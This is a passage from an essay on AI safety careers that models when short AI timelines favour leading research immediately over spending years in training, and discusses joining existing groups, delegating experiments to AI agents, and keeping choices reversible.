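If they are right, someone who starts a PhD now will finish after AI can do the research. Even a two-year MATS residency that begins in early 2027 could end too late. A simple calculation shows when it makes sense to skip training. Suppose a person would do one unit of useful work a year by leading immediately, or *k* units a year after *d* years of training, and AI replaces human researchers in *T* years. Leading immediately produces *T* units and training first produces *k*(*T* − *d*), so leading immediately is better when:

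**T < kd ÷ (k − 1)**

If two years of training would triple someone's output, they should start leading immediately only if AI will replace researchers within three years. If the training would raise their output by only half, the cutoff is six years. On the November forecast, they should start immediately in both cases.

However, most people who train in AI safety do useful research at the same time, and this argument leaves out the value of that research. If a year as a contributor on a strong team is worth as much as a year of leading without experience, training is never the worse choice, however soon AI arrives. Short timelines are a strong argument against spending years in courses, but a much weaker one against joining Apollo or METR, where a new researcher can contribute within weeks.

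The argument for haste therefore holds only if the person would be more useful as an inexperienced lead than as a contributor. That is plausible for someone who has already led research in another field, or whose question no existing group will take on, but less so for a recent fellow with a variation on their mentor's agenda. The new group also has to produce results in time, and one that began in January 2027 and started as slowly as Coordinal might have none before the forecast comes true.

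AI agents make a fast start more realistic. A lead can now give experiments to agents as well as to people, so a founder may be able to test an idea before hiring anyone, and an inexperienced manager can practice without harming anyone's career. But agents don't fix a poor agenda, because they can run hundreds of experiments on a question that isn't worth asking, and a founder who works only with agents will have even fewer colleagues to point this out.

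Human judgment about what to study also has to stay valuable long enough to matter. One of the forecasters' methods extrapolates AI's "research taste", which is much of what a research lead is supposed to contribute. If AI acquires it in 2027, a new lead's taste may be better than AI's for only a few months. The lead could still be useful afterward, for instance by deciding which safety questions AI researchers should work on and whether to trust the answers, but someone more experienced would probably do that better.

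Lifland and colleagues used their forecast to call for a pause or a substantial slowdown, not for more people to start research groups. If governments agreed to either, researchers would have more time and training would become more valuable again. People who want to act on short timelines can limit the harm of being wrong by making choices they can reverse. Geodesic's Puria Radmard, for example, planned to pause a PhD rather than drop out, which would be much harder to reverse.
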